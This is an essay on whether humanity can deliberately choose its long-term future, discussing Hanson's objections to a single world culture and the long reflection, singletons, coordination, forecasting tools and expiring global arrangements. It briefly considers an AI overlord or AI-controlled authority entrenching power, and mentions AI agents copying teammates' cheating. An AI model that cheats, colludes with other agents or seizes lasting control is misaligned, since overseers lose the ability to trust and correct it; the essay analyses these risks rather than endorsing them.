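The economist Robin Hanson thinks collective choice would undermine itself. In *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Hanson (2025) observes that the people who set policy around the world increasingly share one culture, so countries adopt similar policies even without a world government. But he thinks cultural evolution works only when sufficiently different cultures compete. Without that competition, a single world culture would decay, and other cultures would eventually replace it and its decisions.

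A culture without rivals would plausibly be slower to notice its mistakes. However, by Hanson's own account the shared world culture is new, so there is little evidence of how quickly it would decay. Competition between cultures also favours whatever spreads, whether or not it is good for people. For example, it favoured farming, although farming made people less healthy.

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately maintain many different societies. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) similarly proposes aligning civilisation to many sovereign cultures instead of one idea of the perfect society. Hanson replies that a government of very different cultures would find it much harder to stay legitimate, though it might be possible someday. Such a government would have a better chance if it controlled only a few matters, such as weapons that could kill everyone, and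 let cultures compete over the rest.

In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), Hanson objects that small everyday choices add up within decades to changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a far more intrusive world government than one that only prevented nuclear war or pandemics. People would also get used to a static world and come to prefer it. If ending the long reflection required a consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. If 100 groups had to agree, and each independently had a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them would agree would be 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.003%.

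Ord's version of the long reflection is less demanding than the one Hanson attacks, since it requires only the minimum of binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. This avoids most of the intrusion, but people would still make changes in ordinary life that are hard to reverse. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* points out a related problem: people often have to give up some options to reduce the risk of extinction, so they cannot finish making the world safe before they begin to reflect. Some reflection can still happen alongside other decisions, with more time for the few that matter most. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in limited areas for limited periods.

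### A few people or an AI system in charge

The definition of the Choice Transition doesn't require humanity to do the steering. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas list an immortal dictator and a single AI overlord among those who might do it. If one country adopts a ruinous system today, others may overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better example. Bostrom warns that a bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and that surveillance and mind control might let it last forever.

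Assadi thinks AI systems could help a civilisation choose its future because they don't age, can store complicated values without loss, and can return to an earlier state if their goals drift. The same abilities would preserve a tyrant's wishes or an honest mistake equally well, and could make them permanent. A small group could then have the kind of power over later generations that C. S. Lewis feared, without altering anyone's genes.

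More competent government could also be more dangerous. Hanson invented futarchy, a system in which people choose a measure of success and betting markets predict which policies would raise it. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries about a world futarchy whose goal is to preserve itself while pleasing its residents. It might be very good at preventing rivals from emerging, even as its contented population shrank towards extinction. Existing governments seem too clumsy to manage the whole world, which gives some protection against this outcome, but better foresight would remove that protection.

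Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argued in an interview with Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, that power could also become concentrated without a coup. Hadshar's suggestions include giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. *How to make the future better*, an essay by MacAskill, also recommends that AI systems obey the law and refuse to help with coups, that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, and that companies limit even their own executives' access. Such rules have to be adopted early, because a group that already had a decisive lead could ignore them.

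### Whether many choosers could be enough

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between many actors, or a strong advantage for defence. If defence were much easier than attack, a society could ignore its competitors, as Japan did while the sea protected it. Let a be the chance of a world government, b the chance of strong coordination without one, and c the chance of a strong defensive advantage without either. If competition would decide the future in the absence of all three, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least

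(1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c).

If each of the three chances is 30%, the probability that none comes true is 34%. For that probability to fall below 5%, each chance has to be about 63% or more, or at least one has to be very high. Assadi does not defend any particular numbers. The formula may be too pessimistic about the present, since many countries restrict nuclear power even though cheaper energy might make them more competitive. Assadi suspects that this freedom to give up a competitive advantage is temporary, and that it depends on people being rich and technology changing too fast for selection to catch up.

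Many actors can coordinate without a higher authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the fishing area into numbered places. They drew lots for a starting place, and each boat moved one place along every day. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, which was manageable because a boat in the wrong place is easy to see. Limits on AI training would be harder to enforce this way because a secret training run is much harder to detect.

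Hidden information can prevent a deal even when everybody would benefit from one. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war over it. If both believe that country A would win with a probability of 60%, A expects 50 from war and B expects 30. Any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both. But if A believes its chance is 80% and B believes A's chance is 50%, A will demand at least 70 and B will offer at most 60, so they can't reach a deal even though it would spare them a combined loss of 20.

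Each side could correct the other's beliefs by revealing its strength, but doing so might give away the secrets its strength depends on. Assadi hopes for cryptographic methods that prove a single fact and reveal nothing else. Countries would also need a way to hold each other to a deal, since no court can make a powerful state keep its promises. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas suggest that the countries could jointly create an AI system and give it the power to carry out the agreement. Every country would then have to trust that system.

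### Tools for foresight and agreement

Some of the necessary tools exist in early forms. The Forecasting Research Institute, which compares people and language models at predicting events, reported in October 2025 that the best human forecasters were still more accurate, but that models might catch up in about a year. According to The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025), several cryptocurrency organisations and an Indian health agency were testing futarchy. Forecasting and futarchy both work best on questions that are settled soon, because forecasters then learn from their mistakes and traders get paid. The Choice Transition depends on long-range forecasts, such as those about international politics in fifty years, which offer neither benefit.

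AI has also helped people agree. In experiments that Google DeepMind published in 2024, an AI system read the opinions of small groups in Britain on divisive political questions and wrote statements that each group might accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But unlike the participants, a country that agrees to limit its AI research gives up something valuable and has to trust its rivals to do the same.

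AI inspectors could examine a rival's secrets and report only whether it was keeping an agreement, but they remain a proposal. They would be useful in cases like METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, where outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence, because an inspector could consider all of it without publishing it. However, both sides would have to be sure that the inspector could not be deceived or secretly favour one of them, and AI agents that copy their teammates' cheating do not yet justify that trust. Existing contacts between the United States and China on AI do not include any inspections.

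### Keeping choices revisable

*The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people are themselves unsafe as builders and overseers of powerful AI, and that lack of time to think is not humanity's main problem. On this view, a slow and inclusive decision could still be badly wrong, so people would need ways to find and correct their own errors.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes making new global arrangements explicitly temporary, which would reverse the default that worries Hanson. If an arrangement ends after 20 years unless its members renew it, they don't need a consensus to end it. But if renewal requires everyone's consent, a single country can end a useful ban on a dangerous weapon. Requiring a large majority for renewal would be more sensible, since it prevents a small group from prolonging the arrangement and a single country from ending it.

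An expiry date for a global authority is useful only if its members can still enforce it. An authority that controlled all the most capable AI systems could stay in power after its mandate ended. To prevent this, members would need to keep some AI systems, armed forces and sources of information of their own, but this would also make it harder for the authority to enforce its rules while its mandate lasted.

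Some decisions cannot expire. Once settlers are travelling through space at close to the speed of light, nobody who leaves later can overtake them. This is one good reason to delay decisions about space, as Forethought wants to do.
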